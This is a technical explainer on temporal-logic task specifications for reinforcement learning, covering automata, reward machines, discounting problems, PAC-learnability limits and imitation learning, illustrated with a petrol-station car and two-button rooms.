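Checking somebody else's formula is hard too. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people signal temporal logic formulas for a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Approving every formula would have been right about half the time, because half were valid. People were too ready to approve formulas that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety check. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Replacing the symbols with English words made no clear difference.

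The participants worked by hand in an unfamiliar game, while engineers usually have software to help, so 45% is not an estimate of how often engineers get this wrong. But it is evidence against the common claim that people can easily understand formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on anyone but the authors.

Designers don't always have to write the formula themselves. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes tools that accept structured English or drawings, and others that learn a formula from examples of good and bad behaviour. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a program that looks for a run that satisfies one candidate formula but not another, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. This only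 works if the user answers correctly, but people seem to be better at judging single runs than at writing formulas. In Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' surveys, the symposium group made mistakes on only 8% of questions about whether a given run satisfied a formula. In the petrol station example, asking whether the car may visit twice and then stay at home would expose the common mistake.

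## How is a formula turned into something an agent can learn from?

A formula is true or false of a whole run, but a learning algorithm needs a number after every step. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the approach most researchers take. A program translates the formula into an automaton, combines the automaton with the environment, and attaches rewards to the combination. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return. This only helps if that policy also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and it is hard to choose rewards that guarantee this.

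### From formula to automaton

An automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states. At each step it reads which propositions are true and follows a fixed table to its next state. The formula (¬p) U (p ∧ X G ¬p) means "visit the petrol station exactly once". Its automaton has three states and starts in q₀.

| State | Meaning | Next state if the car arrives at the station | Next state otherwise |
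| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₀ | No visit so far | q₁ | q₀ |
| q₁ | One visit | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | More than one visit | q₂ | q₂ |

An endless run has no final state to check, so acceptance depends on which states occur infinitely often. This automaton accepts a run if q₁ occurs infinitely often. Since the automaton can never return to q₁ after leaving it, it accepts only if the car visits the station exactly once.

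A Büchi automaton accepts a run when some accepting state occurs infinitely often. No Büchi automaton whose table always gives exactly one next state can recognise F G up, the formula for swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there. A Rabin automaton can, because it may also require some states to occur only finitely often, in this case the state for "not up". *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) instead uses Büchi automata that allow jumps. The agent gets an extra action that has no effect on the pendulum but moves the automaton to a state from which "up" must hold forever. The agent should jump only when it can keep the pendulum up, because a single fall after the jump makes the run fail.

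The tasks that Rabin automata with exactly one next state can recognise are called ω-regular. They include every task that LTL can express and some that it can't, such as "the light is on at every second step, whatever it does in between". The automaton can be far larger than the formula, which limits how complicated a formula can be in practice.

### Combining the automaton with the environment

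The combination is called a product MDP. Each state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the original probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the state that the automaton's table gives, and with probability 0 otherwise.

The car starts at (s₀, q₀). Its first trip takes it to (s₁, q₁) and back home to (s₀, q₁). A second trip takes it to (s₁, q₂) and (s₀, q₂), and from then on the automaton stays in q₂. No stationary policy could do the task in the original MDP. In the product MDP, the automaton provides the memory the car needs, so a stationary policy can do the task by driving in (s₀, q₀) and staying in (s₀, q₁).

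An agent can learn in the product MDP without anyone constructing it in full. Jackermeier and Abate's program stores the current automaton state and updates it with the propositions it observes. This also works when the transition probabilities are unknown, because every step in the environment provides one step in the product.

### A reward machine for the petrol station

A reward machine is a reward function with finite memory. The machine for the petrol-station task in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* has the same three memory states as the automaton. It gives a reward of 1 for each step that begins in q₁ and 0 for all others.

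| Behaviour | Rewards | Long-run average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never goes | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| Goes once, on the first move | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1 |
| Goes once, on the tenth move | Ten 0s, then 1 forever | 1 |
| Shuttles forever | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 0 |

If the car makes its first visit on its tenth move, its average reward after t steps is (t − 10)/t, which is 0.99 after 1,000 steps and approaches 1. If it visits a second time, however late, it earns nothing afterwards and its average falls towards 0. The long-run average is therefore 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 if it doesn't. When outcomes are random, the expected long-run average equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so a policy that visits exactly once in 70% of runs scores 0.7.

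### Why discounting can spoil the translation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted return instead of a long-run average. In the petrol station example, discounting is harmless and even useful, because it makes the car go at once. But it can do a lot of harm when success may take a long time.

Suppose a robot must satisfy F goal and earns 1 on arrival, with γ at 0.99. It can take a gamble that succeeds at once half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. Or it can keep trying an action that succeeds with probability 0.005 per step, and so succeeds eventually with certainty. The gamble is worth 0.5. The slow action is worth

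0.005 + 0.005(0.995 × 0.99) + 0.005(0.995 × 0.99)² + … = 0.005/(1 − 0.995 × 0.99) ≈ 0.33

The robot therefore gambles, and satisfies the formula with probability 0.5 when it could have done so with probability 1. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the slow action worth about 0.83, so the robot chooses it. But if the slow action succeeded with probability 0.0005 per step, it would be worth 0.33 again.

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward avoids this problem for all transition probabilities, even if the reward comes from a machine with memory. Their proof starts with a direct route that always reaches the goal and a slow route that never does. The designer's rewards must give the direct route a higher return, by some margin. The proof then gives the slow route a tiny probability of reaching the goal at each step. The slow route will now succeed eventually, but probably so late that discounting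 makes any reward after that almost worthless, so its return hardly changes. Finally, the proof gives the direct route a very small chance of failing. The slow route is now more likely to satisfy the formula, but the direct route still has the higher return.

The same argument applies to rewards that depend on the entire history, so more memory can't help. A similar proof covers safety formulas such as G ¬fire.

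A designer who knew the transition probabilities could choose a large enough γ. Alur and colleagues review several translations that work when γ or a similar parameter is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the probabilities the agent is supposed to learn. In practice, people pick a large default value.

A method called eventual discounting takes a different approach. It discounts each visit to an accepting state of the automaton but not the steps between visits. In the example above, the slow action is then worth twice as much as the gamble for any γ. Jackermeier and Abate adapt a theorem by Cameron Voloshin and colleagues on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible satisfaction probability. The shortfall is at most

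2 log(1/γ) × O

where O is the largest number of visits to accepting states that any policy makes, on average, in runs that fail. For F goal, O is 0, because a run that fails never reaches the accepting state, so the policy is optimal. For the petrol station the bound is useless. A car can spend a million steps at home after its first visit, all in the accepting state q₁, and then fail by going out again, so O has no upper limit.

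Eventual discounting also does not reward speed, since arriving after ten steps earns as much as arriving after ten million. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step. They accept a slightly lower probability of satisfying the formula to get a policy that finishes sooner. This tradeoff is reasonable for a delivery robot but harder to defend for a safety rule.

### Average rewards for every ω-regular task

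Long-run averages don't give later rewards less weight, so they avoid the problem with discounting. They still can't express the petrol-station task without memory, but Alur and colleagues show that average rewards with memory work for both reaching a goal and staying safe. For F goal, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step once the robot has reached the goal.

But they also prove that no such machine exists for G F charger ("keep returning to the charger forever") if the machine reads only the propositions. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. A robot that is certain to return once every 1,000 steps averages 0.001. A gamble that keeps the robot at the charger forever half the time, and away from it forever the other half, averages 0.5. The designer could make the machine keep giving that reward for 1,000 steps after each visit, but then a robot that returned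 once every million steps would average only about 0.001. Any machine with finite memory has a similar limit. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for particular states and actions could do better.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that every ω-regular task has a reward machine for which any policy that maximizes the long-run average reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the task. The machine doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities, but it does take the environment's states and actions as input.

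The proof uses end components, which are parts of the product MDP where the agent can stay forever. An end component is a set of states, with some permitted actions in each, that the agent can't leave by taking those actions and within which it can get from any state to any other. It is accepting if a run that visits all its states infinitely often satisfies the automaton's condition. With probability 1, a run eventually settles into an end component, and it satisfies the formula if that component is accepting. For the car, the only accepting end component is the one where it stays at home after exactly one visit.

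An agent can stay inside an accepting end component forever without returning to an accepting state, so giving it 1 for every step there is not enough. For example, suppose a robot that must keep returning to its charger can either wait in the hall or go to the charger and back. The hall and the charger together form an accepting end component, so the robot could earn 1 per step by waiting in the hall forever. To prevent this, the machine picks one action for each state of the component so that following these actions keeps leading back to an accepting state. In the hall, that action is going to the charger. The robot earns 1 per step as long as it follows these actions and earns nothing once it deviates.

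A run with an average of 1 then satisfies the formula with probability 1. Conversely, changing any policy to follow the chosen actions as soon as it reaches such a component gives an average at least as high as the original policy's probability of satisfying the formula. The highest possible average therefore equals the highest possible satisfaction probability, and a policy whose average is within 0.01 of that value also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of it.

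This construction requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the possible transitions are also unknown, the machine must record every transition that has occurred and work out the components from that record. A newly observed transition can change the components, so the machine lets an agent that has deviated start earning reward again.

The record makes the machine enormous. A grid with 100 squares, four actions that always work and three automaton states has up to 1,200 transitions in the product, and so up to 2¹²⁰⁰ possible records. A program can easily update one record, but an algorithm that learns separately about each possible record would never finish. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton. This is often a fair assumption for a robot in a building with a known layout.

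The paper also shows that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, γ is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k, and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so only finitely many rounds fail. Because γ keeps rising toward 1, it eventually becomes large enough, whatever the transition probabilities are. But the agent can't tell when that has happened, and no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance.

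### Learning about every memory state at once

The theorems establish which policy is best, but the agent still has to find it. Combining the environment with a reward machine slows learning, because a basic algorithm has to learn about each environment state separately for every memory state.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that somebody had to program the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm. With access to the machine, the algorithm can work out what each step would have earned in any other memory state. Suppose the car drives from home to the station for the first time. The algorithm adds three experiences to its data:

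- With no earlier visit, the trip changes the memory from q₀ to q₁.
- With one earlier visit, the trip changes it from q₁ to q₂, and the rewards stop.
- With more than one earlier visit, the memory stays in q₂.

Before it makes a second trip, the car can therefore learn that the trip would reduce its reward. The two invented experiences are as reliable as the real one because the car's memory doesn't affect how the road works. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to prove that the method, combined with basic Q-learning, converges to an optimal policy for the machine's discounted rewards.

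The tests used grid worlds, a world of moving balls and a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. The robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It completed about nine laps when trained with the extra experiences, and about six with a hierarchical method, which trains a separate policy for each change of memory state. Under the hierarchical method, the robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot, because the policy for reaching one point was trained without regard to having to turn back. Without the extra experiences or the hierarchy, the same underlying algorithm did no better than random behaviour after 30 million steps.

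The extra experiences help most when the agent often achieves one part of the task by accident while attempting another. Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second task where this doesn't happen, in which the robot must pass a series of points in one direction. On that task, the hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps, while the extra experiences gave unreliable results. They also add computation to every training step, because the algorithm performs one update for each memory state.

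A reward machine can also give bonuses for progress. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculated a potential for each memory state from the machine alone and used it in Ng, Harada and Russell's formula, so the bonuses could not change which policy was best. The bonuses sped up learning in the grid worlds when added to ordinary Q-learning or to the extra experiences, but didn't help in the continuous environments.

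### Policies that accept new formulas

So far, every new formula has required new training. Jackermeier and Abate train a single policy whose input includes a description of the task, so it can attempt formulas it wasn't trained on.

The policy is trained on random sequences of subgoals, each consisting of something to achieve and something to avoid. When a user provides a formula, a program builds its automaton and searches for paths to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each path gives a sequence of subgoals. For the petrol station, the sequence is to reach the station and then avoid it from then on. The program picks the path with the highest estimated value from the agent's current position, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

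Planning with the whole sequence matters because the quickest way to one subgoal can make the next one harder. If a robot must visit a blue zone and then a green one, the nearest blue zone may be the wrong choice if it is far from the green one. Planning this way also matters for safety. The formula (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue requires the robot to reach green or yellow without ever entering blue, so it should head for yellow if blue zones surround the green one.

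Jackermeier and Abate describe each subgoal by listing every combination of propositions that achieves it. These lists grow quickly, because n propositions can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the lists with short formulas. With four propositions, "a ∧ ¬c" stands for four combinations. A network that has learned about a and c separately also has a better chance of handling a new formula that combines them.

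They compared their method, StructLTL, with DeepLTL, LTL2Action and GenZ-LTL. LTL2Action gives the network the formula's grammatical structure, and the network has to learn what the operators mean. GenZ-LTL works on one subgoal at a time. They tested the methods in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot moves between coloured zones, and entering a purple zone makes all the green ones disappear. In the second, it carries crates and vases around a warehouse. The following are the reported success rates, averaged over tasks that can finish.

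| Method | Coloured zones (8 tasks) | Warehouse (10 tasks) | New three-part combinations (6 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StructLTL | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| DeepLTL | 89% | 77% | 41% |
| GenZ-LTL, general version | 77% | 75% | 63% |
| LTL2Action | 49% | 41% | Not tested |

The policies in the last column had trained only on combinations of at most two propositions. DeepLTL's average there combines success rates of 70% to 78% on three tasks with rates of 4% to 12% on the others. A version of GenZ-LTL with hand-designed inputs reached 81% in the coloured zones and usually finished faster than StructLTL. But on the three tasks that require planning ahead, it succeeded only 49% to 65% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for StructLTL.

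This is strong evidence that a policy can carry out many unseen formulas in an environment it has trained in, but it doesn't show that the policy could do so in a new building. StructLTL's developers also ran the comparison themselves, in a warehouse they designed to test complicated combinations of propositions. For endless tasks such as "keep visiting blue and green", they counted how many times the robot completed the cycle in 1,000 steps. That is a sensible measure of progress, but a robot that completes many cycles may still break the formula later.

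### Learning the machine from data

A reward machine can come from a formula, or a language model can draft one from written instructions. An agent can also infer one from experience by looking for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards it has received.

Inferring a reward machine from observed rewards becomes difficult when the rewards vary by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, mine gold or platinum, and take it to market, where prices fluctuate. The same sequence of events might earn 0.95 in one run and 1 in the next, and no ordinary reward machine can produce both. Even when no sequence repeats exactly, a program that tries to match every reward will build a huge machine that mostly describes the noise.

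Their algorithm allows each reward to differ from the machine's prediction by up to a known amount. When a run contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the predicted rewards. If that fails, a general-purpose solver looks for the smallest machine that fits the contradictory runs collected so far. Corazza and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds a machine with the right average rewards and an optimal policy, as long as the noise doesn't hide real differences in average reward. For example, if one event gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2, the algorithm can't tell them apart with a tolerance of 0.5, although their averages are 0.5 and 0.15.

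In the mining example, the algorithm reached the best policy sooner than one that replayed each surprising run 20 times and averaged the results. An older method that ignores noise ran out of time. In a second example, about growing and selling crops, the replay method got stuck because the agent rarely saw the same run twice. All three methods did equally well without noise.

A machine learned this way describes the rewards the agent received, which may not reflect what the designer wanted. If the car earned 1 for every arrival, the algorithm would correctly infer a machine that rewards shuttling. The machine could still be useful, since a designer might spot the mistake more easily in a small diagram than in thousands of rewards.

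All these methods also need a labelling function to detect events. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) train a network to learn the propositions and the machine together using only raw observations and rewards, though they do tell it how many propositions there are. In a small grid world, which the agent saw either as coordinates or as images, their method generally beat a standard network with memory. The advantage was largest for tasks with things to avoid, perhaps because each violation brought an immediate penalty. A learned proposition is just a pattern that helps predict rewards, so somebody has to work out whether it means "at the station" or something that happened to coincide with being there during training.

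### When the labels are wrong

A reward machine can make the effect of a brief labelling error permanent. Suppose that at each step the detector has a 1% chance of reporting an arrival when the car is at home. After 100 steps, there is a 63% chance that it has reported at least one false arrival. Given enough time, the machine is certain to end up in q₂ whatever the car does. Every policy then has a long-run average reward of 0, so the reward no longer distinguishes the right policy from the others.

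Missed arrivals cause the opposite mistake. If the detector misses the car's visit to the station, the machine stays in q₀. A car that follows the machine will then go again and earn full reward for two visits.

One response is to track how likely each memory state is instead of committing to one. Dewidar and Umili's method does this using a network that gives a probability for each proposition. If the network gives a 90% probability of a first arrival, the new estimate is 90% for q₁ and 10% for q₀. A single doubtful reading then doesn't determine the state, but small errors can still add up. If the network gives a 1% probability of arrival at each of 100 steps while the car is parked at home, the estimated probability that the car has never left falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The calculation treats the readings as independent, although they may all come from the same view of a parked car.

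## Can an agent learn to satisfy a formula with a known probability?

A designer who trains a robot to satisfy a formula needs to know when to stop. For most formulas, the designer cannot calculate in advance how much training will produce a policy that satisfies the formula almost as often as any policy could, unless they already know something about the environment's transition probabilities. The equivalent calculation for discounted rewards does not require this knowledge.

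### The PAC guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm with a PAC guarantee returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. For a formula, a policy's value is the probability that it satisfies the formula. For example, if ε is 0.05, δ is 0.1 and the best policy satisfies the formula in 80% of runs, training must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy that satisfies it in at least 75% of runs.

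The algorithm must achieve this after N samples, where a sample is one observed transition. N can depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

Some algorithms meet this standard for discounted rewards. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, explain that with discounting, small changes in the transition probabilities cause only small changes in a policy's value. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards from step t onwards add up to at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01. A transition so rare that the agent never saw it in training probably won't occur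 in those 66 steps either. But on an endless run, a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step makes a fall certain.

### Two rooms that look the same

Yang and colleagues prove that a formula has a PAC guarantee covering all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always decides it. Their proof uses two environments, which we can picture as rooms with two buttons each. In the first room, each press of button 1 has a small probability p of taking the robot to its goal, and each press of button 2 has the same probability of dropping it into a pit it can't leave. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second room the buttons are swapped. The formula is F goal, and in either room a robot that keeps pressing the button that can take it to the goal satisfies the formula with probability 1.

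If no press had any effect during training, the robot's data are equally likely in both rooms, so it can only guess which room it is in. Under any policy, a press eventually takes effect, and a press that leads to the goal in one room leads to the pit in the other. The policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two rooms therefore add up to 1, and for ε below 0.5 it can be within ε of optimal in at most one of them. So if no press had an effect during training, there is at least one room in which the algorithm has no more than a 50% chance of returning a policy within ε of optimal.

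The probability that N presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ. In that room, the algorithm therefore fails with a probability of at least half of this, and the guarantee requires

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

With δ at 0.1, the robot needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is 0.000001. The designer doesn't know p, and for any N they choose, N samples would be too few if p were small enough.

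The same bound holds for every formula that isn't finitary. Yang and colleagues show that each of these formulas has a run whose outcome can still change no matter how long it has lasted, just as a pole that has stayed up so far can still fall. For each one, they build two environments in which the run repeats itself until a rare transition settles the outcome.

Finitary formulas avoid this problem because they have a deadline. Suppose the robot must reach the goal within 100 presses. If p is one in a million, even the best policy has only about a 0.0001 probability of success, so every policy is within 0.0001 of the best. If p is 0.1, the robot will soon find out which button is which. In general, a program can give a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula by the deadline, and an existing algorithm has a PAC guarantee for such rewards.

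Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas or for formulas about reaching a goal. In their example, one action always keeps the agent in a safe state and another makes it leave with a small probability p, so the agent can't tell the two actions apart until it has left the state. Their proof gives one safety formula that no algorithm can learn with a guarantee, whereas Yang and colleagues proved the same for every non-finitary formula.

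Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, made by combining five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three standard learning methods. In the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. For each p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but the number of samples needed to reach 90% rose steeply as p fell. A grid world in which the robot often failed to move gave similar results.

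The algorithms learned the task, which is consistent with the theorem. The researchers had adjusted the training settings so that all 15 would converge within 100,000 steps. They could check this because they had chosen p themselves, but someone training a robot in an unfamiliar building would not know p and so could not check.

### Assumptions that restore the guarantee

A designer can get a guarantee back by ruling out a tiny, unknown p or by making it harmless.

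| What the designer adds | Effect in the two-button rooms |
| --- | --- |
| A deadline | If p is tiny, no policy is likely to succeed in time, so all are nearly optimal |
| A minimum for all non-zero transition probabilities | p can't be below the minimum |
| A map of the possible transitions | The robot knows which button can lead to the goal |
| A limit on how long runs take to settle | A tiny p would exceed the limit |
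| A simulator that can start in any state | None, because a press still takes effect only with probability p |
| Discounting or random time limits | If p is tiny, late successes count for little, so all policies are nearly optimal |

**A minimum probability** lets the agent learn from what it hasn't seen. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If an action could open a door, the chance of it failing 459 times in a row would be below 1%. Perez and colleagues describe algorithms by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues and by Pranav Ashok and colleagues that rely on such a minimum. In the petrol-station example every probability is 0 or 1, so a car that knew this would only have to try each action once in each state. A minimum is much harder to find for a household robot, because its designer has the least data on the rarest events, such as a loose cable.

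Ashok and colleagues' algorithm also gives a weaker guarantee. It runs for a fixed time, then reports a policy and a bound on how far that policy might be from optimal. Yang and colleagues point out that this bound can be 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

A map is enough in the two-button example, but not in general. Suppose either button can lead to the goal or the pit. When a press takes effect, the right button leads to the goal nine times in ten and the wrong button once in ten. Both rooms then have the same map, so the robot again has to wait for a rare event to tell them apart. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu's PAC algorithm assumes a known map, but its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, according to Yang and colleagues.

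Perez and colleagues use **a limit on settling time**. Under a stationary policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. They define the ε-recurrence time, T, as the number of steps within which a run visits every state in such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε, even under the slowest policy. In the two-button rooms with ε at 0.1, T is about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million, so a designer who knows that T is at most 5,000 can rule out the second case.

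Their algorithm builds a model of the environment as it explores. Until the agent has tried an action k times in a given state, the algorithm assumes that the action is certain to succeed there, which encourages the agent to try it. The agent repeatedly works out the best policy for the model, follows it for T steps and updates the model. It stops once it has tried every action k times in every state that its current policy could reach within T steps. The final policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps in which the agent follows a policy more than 9ε from optimal grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

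Perez and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two squares and avoid a trap. Combined with the automaton, the grid had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, their formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state to guarantee a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. At ten actions a second, a physical robot would need almost three months to try one action in one state that many times. In a second experiment, a much smaller k was usually enough, so the formula seems to require far more tries than necessary.

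If the designer knows only the minimum transition probability, they can calculate an upper limit on T, but it can be enormous. With ten states, a minimum probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 600 billion steps.

With a simulator that can start in any state, which researchers call a generative model, an agent doesn't have to find its way to a state, but it may still have to wait for a rare event. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers algorithms that have such a simulator. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* that tasks such as "keep returning to the charger" can remain hard to learn even when every run settles within a few steps.

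In a version of their example, a robot can take a gamble that gives it permanent access to a charger with probability 1/2 and no access otherwise, or it can enter a room where the door to another charger opens with probability β at each try. The room is useless if β is 0, but if β is even slightly above 0, the robot can keep returning to the charger with probability 1, however long each wait. To choose well, the robot has to distinguish a β of 0 from a tiny positive β.

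Wagner and colleagues' algorithm needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples for each state and action, ignoring logarithmic factors. p is a lower limit on the transition probabilities inside the parts of the environment where the agent can stay forever, and B limits the average time a run takes to settle. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. They note that an earlier guarantee by Cameron Voloshin and colleagues requires a known minimum probability as well as the simulator.

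The algorithm can handle a second requirement with its own minimum probability. For example, an agent may need to visit the service points in as many runs as possible while returning to the charger with probability at least 0.9. The best policy may then have to pick at random between two simpler policies at the start and follow the chosen one throughout.

Discounting and random time limits change the task. Yang and colleagues conjecture that translations with a fixed discount factor are PAC-learnable, but leave the question open for geometric LTL, which uses random time limits.

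### Being right eventually

Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee than a PAC guarantee. It means that, with probability 1, the values of the policies an algorithm produces approach the best possible value as training continues. It doesn't guarantee how good the policy is after any particular amount of training.

The algorithm with a rising discount factor in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* provides this weaker guarantee for every LTL formula. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, get a similar result for the task of reaching a goal. Their algorithm does this by repeatedly guessing the minimum transition probability. In stage k, it assumes a minimum of 1/2ᵏ and also uses 1/2ᵏ as both its tolerance and its permitted probability of failure.

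Suppose the true minimum is 0.001 and the best simple policy (stationary and deterministic) beats the next best by 0.01. At stage 10 the guess is 1/1,024, which is below the true minimum, so every stage from then on has a valid PAC guarantee. The tolerance is also smaller than the 0.01 gap, so any simple policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The permitted failure probabilities for these stages add up to about 0.2%, so there is at least a 99.8% chance that all their policies are optimal. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, for the same reason as in the earlier algorithm.

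The earlier theorem for average rewards already establishes that every policy is optimal from some round onwards, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result as convergence in value only. Their own contribution is to relate when this happens to features of the environment instead of a discount factor. But their worst-case guarantee is useless in practice. For ten states, four actions and probabilities in whole tenths, their theorem only guarantees that the gap between the best two policies is at least about 10⁻¹¹⁰.

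Their experiments were much more encouraging. On nine standard benchmarks, the policy's success rate typically settled by stage 2. On one, the best possible success rate was 0, so any policy was optimal. On another, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the best success probability didn't start to converge until about stage 16, so an agent can have an optimal policy long before its calculations can confirm it.

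A designer who stops after a finite number of stages can still get a conditional guarantee. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/1,024, the policy after stage 10 is very likely to be within 1/1,024 of optimal, provided the designer runs as many simulations as the proof requires.

### Does discounted reward really do better?

The PAC guarantee for discounted reward can hold for a policy that is certain to fail. Suppose p is one in a million in the two-button rooms, the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. A robot that always presses the right button has an expected return of about 0.0001, and one that always presses the wrong button has a return of 0. With ε at 0.01, both policies count as nearly optimal, although the first robot is certain to reach the goal eventually and the second is certain to end up in the pit.

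Setting γ to 0.999999 would raise the better policy's return to about 0.5 and make the difference clear. But according to a comparison by Wagner and colleagues, the number of samples needed for each state and action grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by a thousand. Average reward, which gives the distant future full weight, has no PAC guarantee without further assumptions. The obstacle is therefore the infinite horizon, and a designer who went back from formulas to rewards would still face it whenever the distant future mattered.

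Often it doesn't matter. At ten presses a second, a million presses take 28 hours, and few people would want a delivery robot that slow. A deadline describes that task better than F goal does, and it comes with a guarantee. It does matter for "never fall down the stairs", because a fall on the millionth time step is as bad as one on the first. The designer could make the formula finitary by limiting it to the robot's working life, such as ten million time steps. But the number of samples in Yang and colleagues' bound grows at least with the cube of the deadline, so that guarantee would be useless in practice.

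### Neural networks and continuous states

The algorithms with guarantees need finitely many states and actions, and the agent must be able to tell which state it is in. When the states are camera images or joint angles, a robot may never see exactly the same state twice, so counting how often it has tried each action in each state makes little sense. A neural network can apply what it has learned to similar states, but these theorems don't bound its error.

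The impossibility result also applies to neural networks. Yang and colleagues' proof covers any rule for turning samples into a policy, and a neural network trained on identical data from the two rooms can only guess between them. But the theorem concerns the worst possible environment, so it doesn't imply that learning usually fails. StructLTL, for example, succeeded in more than 90% of runs on its test tasks. Its developers measured this by running the trained policy, and no theorem could have guaranteed it beforehand.

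## What do demonstrations tell an agent about the task?

An agent can learn from demonstrations by copying the expert's actions, inferring a reward function from them, or inferring a rule that the expert follows. Any of these methods can go wrong, even when the expert is perfect and the task is very simple.

Suppose an expert drives the petrol-station car for 100 steps, going to the station on the first move, returning on the second and then staying at home. The expert made 99 choices at home and drove off in one of them. A program that copies these choices using only the current state will drive off with probability 1/99 whenever it is at home. In 100 steps it visits the station about once on average, but exactly once in only about 37% of runs. Inferring a Markov reward doesn't help, because the expert's behaviour is optimal only under rewards that make every policy equally good. A program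 that searches for a temporal logic formula can find "visit exactly once", but "go on the first move and never again" fits the demonstration just as well.

### Copying the expert's actions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the current state. This is a prediction problem like reading handwriting, except that the policy's mistakes affect its later inputs. If a driving policy turns the steering wheel the wrong way, for example, it changes its own next view of the road.

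Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the clone visits only such states, so the chance that its first mistake comes at a given step is on average at most ε. After that it may be somewhere the expert never went, where its training taught it nothing, and it may pay the full cost for the rest of the run, which is at most T. Over all T steps, the clone's expected cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

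T × ε × T = εT²

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that regret can be bounded in this way. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because no run can have a higher cost. The actual cost can also be high. On a mountain road where every mistake sends the car into a ravine, a clone with a 1% error rate has an expected cost of about 37 over 100 steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 1.

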